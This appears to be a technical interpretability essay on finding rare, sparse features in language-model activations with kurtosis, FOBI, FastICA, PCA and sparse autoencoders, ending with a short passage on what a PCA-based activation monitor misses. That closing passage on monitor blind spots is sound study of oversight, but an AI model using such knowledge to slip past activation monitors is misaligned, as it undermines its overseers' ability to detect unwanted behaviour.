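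The same happens in superposition. With ten features per dimension (N/d = 10) in random directions, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix range from 4.7 to 17.3 times the variance of one feature. According to random matrix theory, an additional feature produces an eigenvalue outside this range only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(N/d), or about 4.2, in the same units. A feature like the others has a variance of 1, and a rarer one of the same magnitude has less.

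### Whitening and the FOBI matrix

Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has variance 1. We subtract the mean from each activation vector, rotate to the principal components, and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. In matrix form, this is z = C^(−1/2)(h − mean). Because all directions now have equal variance, PCA can no longer rank them. Any remaining differences between directions come from higher moments.

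Whitening also changes the reading. The feature's direction becomes v, proportional to C^(−1/2)w, and the reading vᵀz is proportional to wᵀC⁻¹(h − mean), which gives more weight to coordinates with little background. In the two-coordinate example, this raises the reading's excess kurtosis from 0.14 along w to 0.32. From here on, r and κ refer to the whitened reading, which is the same as the reading along w if the background is even.

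The simplest fourth-order method after whitening is fourth-order blind identification (FOBI). It weights each vector by its squared length and computes the average

M = E[(zᵀz)zzᵀ],

the matrix that Peña, Prieto and Viladomat used to separate clusters. For one feature on a Gaussian background,

M = (d + 2)I + κvvᵀ.

To check this, we can split zᵀz into the squared reading along v and the squares of the other d − 1 coordinates. The average is (κ + 3) + (d − 1) along v and 1 + 3 + (d − 2) along any perpendicular direction, a difference of κ. If κ is positive, v is therefore the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue. This eigenvector gives the direction of highest kurtosis, just as the top eigenvector of a covariance matrix gives the direction of highest variance.

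FOBI works because active tokens have longer activation vectors. The squared length of a background vector averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d), which is 4,096 ± 91 for d = 4,096. A rare feature with r = 10 adds roughly 100. FOBI therefore gives active tokens only slightly more weight than other tokens, and it needs many inputs to average out the noise.

We can estimate how many. Subtract d from each squared length, which leaves the eigenvectors of the exact matrix unchanged but makes the sample average less noisy. (If the sample itself supplies the covariance matrix for whitening, this subtraction changes nothing but the eigenvalues.) The weights now have variance 2d, so each off-diagonal entry of the averaged matrix has a sampling error of about √(2d/n). A symmetric d by d matrix of such errors hides a rank-one term smaller than √d times the error of one entry. The feature is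 visible if κ > d√(2/n), so the number of inputs is about

n ≈ 2d²/κ².

This is a heuristic estimate that treats the sampling errors as Gaussian and assumes there are enough active tokens that their number does not matter. If the squared lengths varied by 10% instead of the 2.2% of a Gaussian, the required number would rise about twentyfold. The table compares the estimate with PCA on an even background at d = 4,096.

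| r | p | Inputs for PCA | Inputs for FOBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10⁻³ | 6.6 million | 96 million |
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 0.41 million | 0.50 million |
| 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 41 million | 35 million |
| 20 | 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 million | 0.15 million |
| 20 | 10⁻⁵ | 256 million | 13 million |

When the feature adds little variance, κ is about r⁴p, and FOBI needs 2d/r⁴ times as many inputs as PCA. FOBI therefore needs fewer inputs than PCA once r⁴ exceeds about 2d, whatever the activation rate. At d = 4,096, the threshold is r = 9.5. Equivalently, r² must exceed √(2d), so the feature being active must increase a token's squared length by more than one standard deviation.

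For a fixed sample size, the better method depends on how rare the feature is. PCA and FOBI have the same detection threshold, r⁴ = 2d, when p = 1/√(2n), which is about 700 active tokens in a million inputs. PCA can detect more common features at a lower r than FOBI can, while the reverse is true for rarer features. With a million inputs and p = 10⁻⁴, PCA needs r above 25 and FOBI needs r above about 16. Along a known direction, r = 3.5 was enough for the kurtosis test. An uneven background gives FOBI a further advantage, because PCA may then fail at any sample size.

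Grozavescu and Girolami measured both kinds of threshold for two equally large Gaussian clusters, the opposite of a rare feature. They multiplied the gap between the clusters by a factor, the gain, and recorded the smallest gain at which each method found the separating direction to within 15°. With 1,024 dimensions and 4,096 samples, kurtosis needed a gain of 0.92 and PCA needed 2.20. With 32 dimensions and 262,144 samples, kurtosis needed 0.49 and PCA needed 0.22.

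PCA had the lower threshold when data were plentiful, because more data make it possible to look for weaker signals, and weakening a signal reduces its fourth cumulant much faster than its variance. The same is true in the estimate for rare features, where, for any fixed p, PCA has the lower threshold once n exceeds 1/(2p²).

The two methods broke even at about n = 0.6d², but this number depends on the setup. Requiring an accuracy of 10° doubled it, and accepting 20° halved it. When the gap between the clusters was the strongest source of variance, the break-even point fell to 0.006d². The kurtosis search also had an advantage because Grozavescu and Girolami gave it the true subspace containing the signal, while PCA had to estimate that subspace from all d dimensions.

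### FastICA

FOBI compresses the fourth-order tensor into a matrix, which discards information. FastICA, a widely used algorithm for independent component analysis (ICA), uses the reading along a candidate direction instead. In its kurtosis version, it starts from a unit vector u, replaces it with

E[z(uᵀz)³] − 3u,

rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. For one feature on a Gaussian background, this expression equals κ(vᵀu)³v. With exact averages, a single step would therefore find v from almost any starting point.

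Several features in perpendicular directions each contribute such a term, and cubing gives extra weight to the feature closest to u. Suppose two features with equal κ have overlaps of 0.6 and 0.3 with the starting vector. Their overlaps are in the ratio 8 to 1 after one step and 512 to 1 after two.

Sampling error makes the starting point matter much more. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has an overlap of 1/64 with v, and cubing this gives about 1/262,000. For κ = 8.2, the feature therefore contributes about 0.00003 to the first step, while the sampling error has a total length of about √(6d/n), or 0.16 with a million inputs. The overlap would grow from a random start only with roughly 6d³/κ² inputs, about six billion here.

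*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Tensor PCA and Related Problems via Communication Complexity* (Dudeja and Hsu, 2024) shows that common iterative methods, such as gradient descent and the power method, need more iterations when the sample isn't large enough. The paper proves a lower bound on the product of the number of inputs, the number of passes over the data and the memory, so reducing one requires increasing another.

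A good starting point avoids most of this difficulty. For r = 10, p = 10⁻³ and a million inputs, the leading eigenvector of FOBI should lie about 45° from v, and FastICA could then refine it to within roughly 13° of v. If we knew which thousand inputs the feature was active on, averaging their activation vectors would give an only slightly better estimate, about 11° from v.

### Could another method need fewer inputs?

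In principle, a much smaller sample contains enough information. Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) study this in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, using the spiked cumulant model. The task is to tell whether a dataset is pure Gaussian noise or noise plus a non-Gaussian variable along one unknown direction. After whitening, both kinds of data have the identity as their covariance matrix.

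Provably, no method can reliably find the direction if the number of inputs, n, grows more slowly than the dimension, d. In experiments, an exhaustive search over all directions whose coordinates are ±1 began to succeed at about n = d. This search takes exponential time, so it could be run only in small dimensions. For methods that run in polynomial time, the threshold appears to be about d² inputs. At d = 4,096, the two thresholds are about 4,096 and 17 million inputs.

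Székely and colleagues support the d² threshold by proving that polynomials of slowly growing degree in the data cannot distinguish the two cases if n is well below d². A conjecture would extend this result to all polynomial-time methods, under some conditions on the distributions. When n is above d², a polynomial of degree four in each input can distinguish the cases.

Consistent with this, their two-layer networks learned the task when n was proportional to d² but not when it was proportional to d. Networks with a fixed, random first layer failed even with d² inputs. Without whitening, the extra variance would have made the task solvable with about d inputs.

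One of their bounds contains the product n(κ/d)², where κ is the excess kurtosis after whitening. The same product appears in the FOBI estimate. Their theorems assume a symmetric variable whose distribution does not change as n and d grow. In the experiments, the variable took two values equally often, so its excess kurtosis was negative.

The d² threshold is the fourth-order case of a general pattern. In *Statistical and Computational Limits for Cumulant Tensor Inference*, Tang, Han and Zhang (2026) give evidence that detecting a nonzero cumulant of order k is computationally hard when n is well below d^(k/2), again under a low-degree conjecture. They do not assume that the cumulant comes from a few directions. With more than d² inputs, polynomial-time algorithms can detect the fourth cumulant and estimate it consistently.

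They also find a range in which estimating the cumulant tensor is computationally easier than detecting whether it is zero. This is because they measure the tensor's size by its spectral norm, which is NP-hard to compute for a general tensor. For the fourth cumulant of whitened data, this norm is closely related to the largest excess kurtosis along any direction, so an accurate estimate of the tensor doesn't necessarily reveal the direction of greatest kurtosis.

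The strength of the signal matters too. For a rank-one tensor observed with Gaussian noise, Dudeja and Hsu place the conjectured hard range where the number of inputs times the squared signal strength lies between d and d^(k/2). If we apply this rule to a rare feature, whose cumulant of order k is about r^k·p, and ignore constants, an efficient method needs

n ≈ d^(k/2)/(r^k·p)² = (√d/r²)^k/p².

This combines the two results heuristically, but it explains why the comparison between PCA and FOBI hardly depends on p. Lower orders need fewer samples when r is below d^(1/4), which is 8 at this width, and higher orders need fewer when r is above it. This also holds between the third and fourth orders. Along a known direction, the fourth moment needed fewer samples than the variance once r reached about 1.9.

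### What extreme sparsity changes

The d² threshold applies to a fixed distribution, which has a fixed κ, so it is of little use for features that become ever rarer. Without a background, such features fit the planted sparse vector problem. The n readings along the feature's direction form a vector whose entries are almost all zero. This vector is a linear combination of the d columns in the table of activations, and the problem is to find it among all the combinations that look like noise.

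With κ ≈ 1/p, the FOBI estimate becomes about 2(dp)² inputs. At d = 4,096 and p = 0.1, using the exact κ of 5.1 gives about 1.3 million. At p = 0.01 the estimate falls to 3,700, which is less than d. More inputs than that are still needed, because whitening requires n to exceed d, and the sample must also contain several active tokens. Thus, when a feature is extremely sparse and there is no background, finding its direction no longer takes on the order of d² inputs.

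With a background, the estimated number of inputs needed again grows with d². When the feature adds little variance, the estimate becomes 2d²/(r⁸p²), which increases as the feature gets rarer. At r = 10, the fewest inputs are needed at an activation rate near 1%, where κ peaks at 23.6 and the estimate is about 60,000 inputs. Therefore, neither the d² lower bound nor the favourable result for a sparse vector without background can be applied to every rare feature.

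### Features that are not there

Searching for non-Gaussian directions can also produce false discoveries. Suppose the data are n = 2d samples of pure Gaussian noise in d dimensions. For any d − 1 of the samples, there is a direction perpendicular to all of them. About half of the samples' projections onto that direction are exactly zero and the rest are Gaussian, so the excess kurtosis is about 3. This excess comes only from the freedom to choose the direction after seeing the data.

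*Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals* (Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar, 2023) describes two extremes that Bickel, Kur and Nadler established in 2018 for Gaussian noise. If d/n goes to infinity, then for any distribution, some projection of the data is close to it. If d/n goes to zero, all projections look Gaussian. When n is comparable to d, non-Gaussian projections exist, but not every shape is possible.

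Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I*, determine which shapes an algorithm can find in noise when n is comparable to d. Their result covers algorithms whose output depends smoothly on the data, including many gradient-based ones. They describe the reachable distributions of the readings' absolute values using a random walk that can adjust its step size as it goes. At any moment, the root-mean-square difference between the step size and 1 can be at most √(d/n). At n = d this limit is 1, so the step size can be 0, but with 4,096 dimensions and a million inputs the limit is 0.064.

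False discoveries are possible even in a sample of a million tokens. The overall shape of the readings is close to Gaussian in every direction, but a single large reading can make the kurtosis large. For example, along the direction of any one token's whitened vector z, that token's reading is the length of z, about √d = 64, which contributes d²/n to the average fourth power. For pure noise with a million inputs, the excess kurtosis along this direction is about 17, twice the 8.2 of a real feature with r = 10 and p = 10⁻³.

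There is such a direction for every token. A search that maximises kurtosis will therefore return a single token's direction instead of the feature's, unless n is above about d²/κ, or two million. Tang and colleagues find the same d²/n term in the error of the sample fourth-cumulant tensor. This term is negligible compared with the unavoidable error of √(d/n) only when n is well above d³, or 69 billion. FOBI is less vulnerable to single tokens, because each has little effect on its matrix.

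Removing the largest reading exposes this kind of false discovery, as it did for outliers along a known direction. Measuring the kurtosis again on a second sample generally exposes false discoveries of other kinds too. Activations along a direction 45° from the real feature's would still have an excess kurtosis of about 2 in a fresh million tokens, hundreds of standard errors above zero, while those along a direction fitted to noise would have none.

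A second sample cannot supply a direction that the search missed. Grozavescu and Girolami added pure noise coordinates to their data, which made the search harder without changing the information about the clusters. The directions the search found had a kurtosis near zero in new data. With 12,800 validation samples, the true direction, which the search had never found, scored better than the one it had selected. With 800 validation samples, the wrong direction could score better.

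Mukherjee and colleagues get a more positive result by measuring non-Gaussianity with the 2-Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance readings must move to turn one distribution into another. If d/n is small enough, directions that look far from Gaussian in the sample lie mostly in the subspace that contains the signal. They leave open how to find these directions efficiently. Rare features are also hard to detect with this measure. If a feature shifts a fraction p of the readings by r background standard deviations, shifting those readings back removes it, so the distance from the background distribution is at most r√p. For r = 10 and p = 10⁻⁴, this is only 0.1 standard deviations.

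### More features than dimensions

So far the search has been for one feature on a Gaussian background. A layer in superposition contains more features than dimensions, but standard ICA returns at most d features from a layer with d dimensions. ICA requires the components to be uncorrelated, so their directions must be perpendicular after whitening, and a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer with 4,096 dimensions stores 20,000 features, ICA misses at least 15,904 of them. The same limit applies to ICA results on language models.

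ICA may also distort the directions it returns, because features in superposition overlap and forcing the components to be perpendicular can move them away from the true directions. The pentagon shows both problems, since it has five features, no two of them perpendicular, and ICA returns only two perpendicular directions. The pentagon's fourth cumulant is also the same in every direction, so ICA cannot use kurtosis to choose between pairs of axes.

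FOBI also fails when the features are too alike. Each independent feature adds a rank-one term to the matrix M. Whitening makes the features' covariance matrices add up to the identity, so if all N features have the same magnitude and activation rate, and their directions have the same length after whitening, their terms in M add up to a multiple of the identity. M then contains no information about the directions, however sparse the features are. A feature can stand out only if it contributes more to M than the rest.

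FastICA does not lose the directions in this way, because cubing the reading gives extra weight to features whose directions are close to u. If we ran it from many starting points without requiring the components to be perpendicular, it could in principle find more than d features, since the kurtosis can have more than d local maxima. Each search would still be subject to the sampling error and false discoveries described above.

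### Small targets in hyperspectral images

Researchers in remote sensing have used skewness and kurtosis to find rare signals for decades. A hyperspectral camera records the brightness of each pixel at many wavelengths, so each pixel is a vector, like a network's activations, and a small object is like a feature active on only a few pixels. *Unsupervised Target Detection in Hyperspectral Images Using Projection Pursuit* (Chiang, Chang and Ginsberg, 2001) tested these statistics on an aerial image of 64 by 64 pixels showing 15 panels on a grass field. The panels were made of five materials and came in three sizes, from 1 to 3 metres square, and each pixel covered 1.5 metres.

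The centres of the panels filled 19 of the 4,096 pixels, so each material appeared in about one pixel in a thousand. Chiang and colleagues chose 12 of the 169 usable wavelength bands, whitened the data, and used an evolutionary algorithm to find the direction with the greatest skewness or kurtosis. After each search they set the pixels in the extreme tail to zero so that the next search would find something else. They also tried two combinations of skewness and kurtosis.

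All four measures revealed the 15 panels in the first three projections, including the smallest ones, which are invisible to the eye. With kurtosis or skewness, the only false alarms were three pixels in a line of trees. PCA, which relies on second moments (here the correlation matrix instead of the covariance matrix), also showed the panels, but only in its fourth, fifth and sixth components, because the larger areas of grass and trees dominated the first three.

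The search was much easier than it would be in a language model. It had 4,096 pixels as samples in 12 dimensions, about 28 times the square of the dimension. The same ratio in 4,096 dimensions would require about 480 million tokens.

*Linear Spectral Random Mixture Analysis for Hyperspectral Imagery* (Chang, Chiang and colleagues, 2002) repeated the experiment using a form of ICA on all 169 bands. Here d² is seven times the number of pixels, but the method still found every panel, presumably because the panels contrasted strongly with the background. The panels appeared in the second to sixth components, and the first contained an unidentified object in the forest. Flagging the brightest 0.3% of pixels in the panel components caught all 19 panel centres, with seven false alarms for kurtosis and nine for skewness. A stricter threshold gave no false alarms but missed six centres.

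A second image, of a volcanic field in Nevada, contained a much rarer feature, an anomaly that covered two of its 40,000 pixels. The anomaly was invisible to the eye, but other detection methods had already found it. Kurtosis put it in the first component whether Chang and colleagues asked for four, five or nine components. Skewness missed it with four and five, and with nine showed it only together with areas of shade. But in the nine-component run, skewness found both the shade and a volcanic rock called rhyolite, which kurtosis failed to separate. Chang and colleagues concluded that skewness may be better for classifying large areas and kurtosis for finding small targets.

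## Do activations of real language models show the pattern?

Liu and Han come closest to a direct test. They collected a million activation vectors per layer from three small language models (GPT-2 Small, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B Base) run on a public text collection. They divided each vector by its length (called row scaling because each vector is a row in the table of activations), then measured the excess kurtosis of the readings along three kinds of directions.

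### Random, SAE and ICA directions

Some of the directions were random (32,768 per layer), some came from publicly released sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the rest were those that ICA found after whitening. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a dictionary of directions, using only a few for each token. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has dimensions.

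In all three models, readings along random directions were close to Gaussian. SAE directions had higher excess kurtosis, and ICA directions had the highest.

Superposition predicts the difference between random and SAE directions. One released SAE for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that about 82 of these directions are active on an average token. Suppose they are the layer's real features, with equal rates, equal magnitudes and random directions. Each is then active on 0.5% of tokens and raises the variance along its direction by 14%. The interference formula gives a κ of about 3 along each feature and 0.04 along a random direction. Real rates and magnitudes vary widely, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they correctly predict that κ is higher along SAE directions than along random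 ones.

ICA selects directions because they are non-Gaussian, so their high kurtosis mainly shows that the algorithm worked. The raised kurtosis of SAE directions is stronger evidence, because SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately and their training objective has no term for kurtosis. This evidence is still not fully independent, since an SAE can use only a few directions per token, which favours directions along which most tokens have a reading near zero.

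### What the ICA components respond to

To find out whether the ICA directions mean anything, Liu and Han drew 50 components at random from each model. They labeled each one after inspecting its strongest examples and trying it on their own prompts. They had high confidence in 127 of the 150 labels. A second annotator tested those 127 on new prompts, some that should activate the component and some that should not, and found support for 121 labels and partial support for the other six.

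The published list of these components includes their excess kurtosis, κ. The median is about 20, which a feature of constant magnitude can reach only if it is active on 4% of tokens or fewer. Nineteen components have a κ above 100, and eleven have a κ below 3. Components with low kurtosis were much harder to label. Liu and Han had high confidence in 125 of the 139 labels for components with a κ of 3 or more, but in only two of the eleven below 3. But high kurtosis does not guarantee a clear meaning. A Qwen component with a κ of 184 has only a low-confidence label, "Memorized string in code snippet".

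ICA might also have fitted noise, because Liu and Han measured kurtosis on the same tokens they used to search for directions. In pure Gaussian noise, the direction of a single token has an excess kurtosis of about d²/n, which for a million tokens is 0.6 in GPT-2 and 5.3 in Gemma 2 2B. Of the 50 components in each model, 49 in GPT-2 and 43 in Gemma exceed these values. A token with an unusually long whitened vector could produce a higher kurtosis, but a direction fitted to one such token would be unlikely to respond correctly to new prompts.

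Components with high kurtosis tend to respond to single words. To measure how much text it takes to activate a component strongly, Liu and Han took its strongest examples and fed the model only the last few tokens of each, up to 11. They recorded the shortest excerpt on which the component was again among the 15 strongest, with the same sign. The rank correlation between the length of this excerpt and excess kurtosis was between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Of the 19 sampled components with a κ above 100, 18 have labels that name particular words, word fragments or punctuation, such as "any", "data" or a closing square bracket. Components for broader subjects have a much lower κ, for example 4.3 for accusations of bad behaviour and 5.4 for cryptography and computer security.

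Directions that track a subject may have lower kurtosis than word detectors because a subject lasts for many tokens, which raises the activation rate, and its strength varies over those tokens. For example, a GPT-2 component for finance responded to "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash" in the same sentence. Whatever the reason, a search that ranks directions by kurtosis will put word detectors first and may rank a more important subject far below them.

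One component in the sample resembles the citation feature used as an example earlier. Liu and Han labelled it "Scientific research, Citation", and its κ is 33. The second annotator narrowed the label to the full stop after the title in a scientific reference. A component that seems to represent a broad property of the text can actually respond to one punctuation mark, which makes it rarer than its first label suggests.

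Liu and Han also compared ICA with PCA on a standard benchmark that picks the few directions that best separate two classes of text, trains a linear classifier on them and tests it on new texts. ICA directions consistently gave higher accuracy than principal components and were competitive with SAEs. Non-Gaussianity was therefore a better guide than variance for finding directions that carry recognisable information.

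### How often is the component for "after" active?

The highest kurtosis in the sample, 298, belongs to a component in the first layer of GPT-2 that responds to the word "after". If it represents a feature of constant magnitude, the formula without background gives

1/(p(1 − p)) − 6 = 298,

so p is about 0.33%. A Gaussian background would lower the kurtosis, and the feature would then have to be rarer to reach the same value. The component can therefore be active on at most about 0.33% of tokens.

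This bound is weaker if the feature's magnitude varies. The feature's own excess kurtosis is then about c/p, so the bound rises to about 1% for half-normal magnitudes and 2% for exponential ones. Without any assumption about the magnitudes, a κ of 298 implies that strong activations are rare but puts no bound on how often the feature is active, because it could be weakly active on most tokens and very strongly active on a few.

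The scores on individual prompts help narrow this down. After whitening, ICA scores have variance 1. If every active token has a score of size s and the background is Gaussian, the feature's share of the variance is λ ≈ κ/s² and its activation rate is p ≈ κ/s⁴. Liu and Han give scores for four GPT-2 components, each on two prompts that should activate it. The table applies both formulas to each score separately.

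| Component | κ | Size of the two scores | Implied activation rate | Implied increase in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "after" | 298 | 22.4 and 22.7 | 0.11–0.12% | 137–145% |
| Scientific citation | 33 | 9.5 and 16.0 | 0.05–0.41% | 15–58% |
| Repeated section header | 23 | 7.5 and 11.2 | 0.15–0.73% | 23–69% |
| Video-game language | 31 | 16.4 and 21.5 | 0.015–0.043% | 7–13% |

The estimate for "after" is plausible, since the word makes up roughly one in a thousand words of ordinary English. But its variance is larger than the background's, so it is not an example of a feature that barely changes the variance. The component for video-game language is a much better example. If the estimate is right, this component is active on two to four tokens in 10,000, increases the variance along its direction by about a tenth, and has an excess kurtosis of 31.

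These estimates are rough. The annotators wrote the prompts to activate the components, so the scores may be higher than usual. If a typical active token scored half as much, the implied share of the variance would be four times as large and the implied rate 16 times as large. However, the increases apply to the whitened reading, which suppresses as much of the background as a linear reading can. The increase can only be smaller along the feature's own direction in the original activations.

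The feature's direction is uncertain, and the measured kurtosis depends on it. The SAE direction closest to the "after" component is about 64° away from it, yet that SAE direction was the most active in the dictionary on the component's strongest example. The two methods detect the feature on the same inputs but give it different directions.

A proper test of the theory would plot activation rate, variance and kurtosis together for features whose presence is known independently of the activations, such as particular words or languages. Liu and Han do not do this. SAEs could supply some of the missing data, because they give an activation rate and a magnitude for every direction in their dictionaries, but published results tend to summarise only one of the two.

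*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* counts an SAE direction as alive only if it is active on more than about 0.094% of tokens. In GPT-2, 2,962 of 3,072 directions pass this test. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only 5,098 of 14,336 do, so almost two thirds of the dictionary is active on fewer than one token in a thousand or never. These counts confirm that SAEs contain many rarely active directions, but they don't measure how large the activations are. The cut-off also excludes the directions that would be most useful for testing the theory at low activation rates.

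### Massive activations

All of Liu and Han's results are for scaled vectors, and results for unscaled ones would be very different. In language models, a few tokens have enormous values in certain coordinates, known as massive activations. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the first principal component accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Training creates this imbalance, since the component's share grows from 5% at the input to 93% by the fourth layer in Pythia-160M but stays near 4% or 5% in untrained copies.

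In one layer of Qwen3-8B, 0.8% of the tokens account for nearly all of the variance. Removing them lowers the first principal component's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%. The result is the same whether the cut-off is 5, 10 or 20 times the median length of the activation vectors, so these tokens form a clearly separate group. To have this much effect, such a small group must be about 200 times as far from the other tokens as an ordinary token typically is from the mean.

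Massive activations behave like a rare feature with an extremely large magnitude. The feature dominates the variance, so λ is nearly 1. With p = 0.8%, the excess kurtosis along its direction is about 120.

Massive activations also distort measurements along other directions. A random direction has a similarly small overlap with every principal component, including the first. The massive tokens therefore contribute about 99.7% of the variance along a typical random direction too, and give it an excess kurtosis of more than 100. Without some correction, almost every direction would appear to belong to a rare feature.

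The massive tokens also hide the ordinary features. For example, a feature with r = 10 and p = 0.001 would have a κ of 8.2 on the other tokens alone. If its direction overlaps with the first principal component as much as a random direction does, including the massive tokens makes the background variance about 340 times as large. The feature's contribution to κ falls by the square of that factor, to less than 0.0001. The measured kurtosis is still large, but almost all of it comes from the massive tokens.

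The simplest remedy is to drop the first token of each passage, as in the earlier GPT-2 example. This also works for Llama-3.1-8B, where the first component's share falls from 97% to 3%. It fails for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the share is still 99.7%, because massive activations also occur at later positions.

### What row scaling removes and loses

Row scaling gives every token's activation vector the same length. The massive tokens still point in nearly the same direction and remain a rare feature along it, but their share of the total variance falls to about their share of the tokens, which is 0.8% in the Qwen3-8B example. Their projections onto a random direction are no larger than those of other tokens, so they no longer give the distribution of projections a heavy tail.

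Measurements on GPT-2 agree with this. If an SAE reconstructs the first principal component almost perfectly, its relative error in the other components is about 1/(1 − q) times its overall relative error, where q is the first component's share of the variance. For one released GPT-2 SAE, this factor is 10.9 in the original activations and 1.03 after centring and scaling each vector. These factors imply that the first component's share fell from about 91% to 3%.

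Scaling also made ICA more reliable. With a million tokens, ICA met Liu and Han's strict convergence criterion on 2 of the 12 GPT-2 layers without scaling and on 8 with it.

Differences in spread between tokens can raise the excess kurtosis even without a sparse feature, and row scaling also evens out these differences. The nearly Gaussian readings along random directions therefore result partly from the scaling and do not show that the original activations look Gaussian.

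Scaling activation vectors to the same length removes the information in their length. In Pythia-1.4B, the first principal component has a correlation above 0.999 with length, so scaling largely discards that component. Length is sometimes informative. In Llama-3.1-8B, it explains 32% of the variance in the next token's surprisal (the negative log of the probability the model assigned to it), but only 2% to 6% in GPT-2, the Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B.

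Scaling also weakens strong features. In GPT-2, with 768 dimensions and an even background, a typical vector is about 28 background standard deviations long. A feature with r = 10 lengthens the vector by 6%, which makes the feature's scaled reading 6% smaller and the fourth power of that reading 22% smaller. At r = 35, the reading is 38% smaller. Every other reading on the same token shrinks by the same factor, so features that were independent before scaling become slightly dependent.

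A large constant offset can make scaling ineffective. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* distinguishes massive activations on individual tokens from coordinates with a large, nearly constant value on every token. A constant offset affects neither the covariance nor the kurtosis, since both are computed after subtracting the mean. But Liu and Han scale the vectors before subtracting the mean. If the offset were much larger than the variation around it, all ordinary vectors would already have about the same length, and scaling would do little to even out their spread. This is a greater concern for some protein and vision models than for GPT-2, where the offset is smaller than the variation.

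### Do sparse autoencoders miss rare features too?

An SAE can represent more features than the layer has dimensions and can find directions that can't be identified from the covariance matrix. In the pentagon example, PCA's choice of axes is arbitrary, but a dictionary with the five correct directions can reconstruct each token's activation from very few of them.

But the usual training objective gives rare features little weight. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) write this objective as the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for using too many directions. If a dictionary has no direction for a feature, it can at best add the feature's average to every reconstruction. This leaves a squared error of a²p(1 − p), which is exactly the feature's contribution to the covariance matrix.

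Suppose a dictionary has room for one more direction. Learning a feature with a = 5 and p = 10⁻⁵ would reduce the average error by 0.00025. Another feature, active on 10% of tokens with an average squared magnitude of 1, contributes 0.1. If splitting that feature into two more specialised directions improved its reconstruction by only 1%, the error would fall by 0.001, four times as much. The SAE would do better to split the common feature, even though the rare one is much more conspicuous on the tokens where it occurs. (The other features are assumed not to interfere.)

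The same pattern holds in the opposite case. Massive activations are rare but so large that a²p is enormous, and SAEs devote many directions to them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds between 38 and 106 directions per dictionary that jointly reconstruct the first principal component, although one would suffice. On massive tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE uses about 63 of its 64 allowed directions for this reconstruction.

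Overall reconstruction scores are too coarse to reveal whether an SAE has missed rare features. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained. The layer has 3,584 dimensions, so a feature that adds 10% to the variance along a typical direction contributes about 0.003% of the variance outside the first component, and about three parts in 100 million of the total.

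Whitening the activations before training removes part of the problem. In Qwen-2.5-7B it lowered the error outside the first component by 39% but raised the total error. After whitening, a feature's weight depends on its magnitude relative to the background, so a feature in a direction with little background variance gets more weight. But its weight is still proportional to p, so whitening does not compensate for rarity.

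Many SAEs contain dead directions, which never become active on any input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* traces most of them to a large constant offset in the activations, rather than to a failure to learn rare features. The offset gives some directions a negative input on every token before training begins, so they never become active and never learn. With identical settings, almost no directions were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structure. Subtracting the mean lowered the share of dead directions at the start of training from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3.

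For every language model in the study, at least one SAE had no dead directions, so dead directions are poor evidence about rare features in language models. A few layers, mostly in protein and genomic models, kept dead directions even after mean subtraction because a small number of directions held most of the variance. Whitening the activations fixed this problem, which suggests that uneven variance can stop an SAE from using its whole dictionary.

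An SAE direction may instead be active on a large fraction of tokens. If it represents a feature of constant magnitude that is active on 21% to 79% of tokens, its excess kurtosis is negative, so a search for large positive kurtosis would miss it. The squared-error loss of an SAE favours such a feature, as PCA does. One of the GPT-2 components in Liu and Han's sample has an excess kurtosis of −1.1. A feature of constant magnitude without background would have this value if it were active on 29% or 71% of tokens, but so would a quantity that varies almost evenly over a range. The annotators could not say what the component represents.

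Frequent activity can also be an artefact. A large offset makes some SAE directions active on every token, for the same reason that it makes others inactive. Some frequently active directions also come in opposite pairs. In 2025, Sun and colleagues found such pairs in SAEs for Gemma 2, with both directions lying along the first principal component. Such a pair probably represents the positive and negative sides of one continuous quantity, which would mean that its activation rates don't measure how often two separate features occur.

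The most relevant evidence comes from Templeton and colleagues (2024), who looked for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in the dictionaries of SAEs. According to Engels and colleagues' summary, SAEs were more likely to have learned concepts that occurred more often. Training on squared error should produce this result if concepts of the same kind have similar magnitudes. Engels and colleagues also cite work by Bussmann and colleagues showing that larger SAEs use some of their new directions for features that smaller SAEs lack and others to divide existing features more finely.

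Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the reconstruction error comes from missing features. They predicted each SAE's error with a linear function of the original activations, using about 247,000 activations per model from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. As dictionaries grew, the total error in the middle layers of the Gemma models shrank, but the part this function could not predict stayed about the same. They therefore attributed the part that shrank to features the smaller SAEs had not learned.

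This estimate depends on the unpredictable part staying constant for even larger SAEs, and it does not identify the missing features or their activation rates. Larger SAEs also had their largest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Learning one rare feature would reduce the error only on the few tokens where it is active, so much of the remaining error probably has another source.

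## What does a monitor built on principal components miss?

A PCA-based monitor estimates a mean and a covariance matrix from reference data, usually activations on inputs believed to be normal, and scores new activations against these estimates. A rare feature barely changes the estimates, but the monitor may still flag an input on which the feature is active. That input lies about r background standard deviations from the mean along w, and some scores weight this distance heavily because the reference data vary little in that direction.

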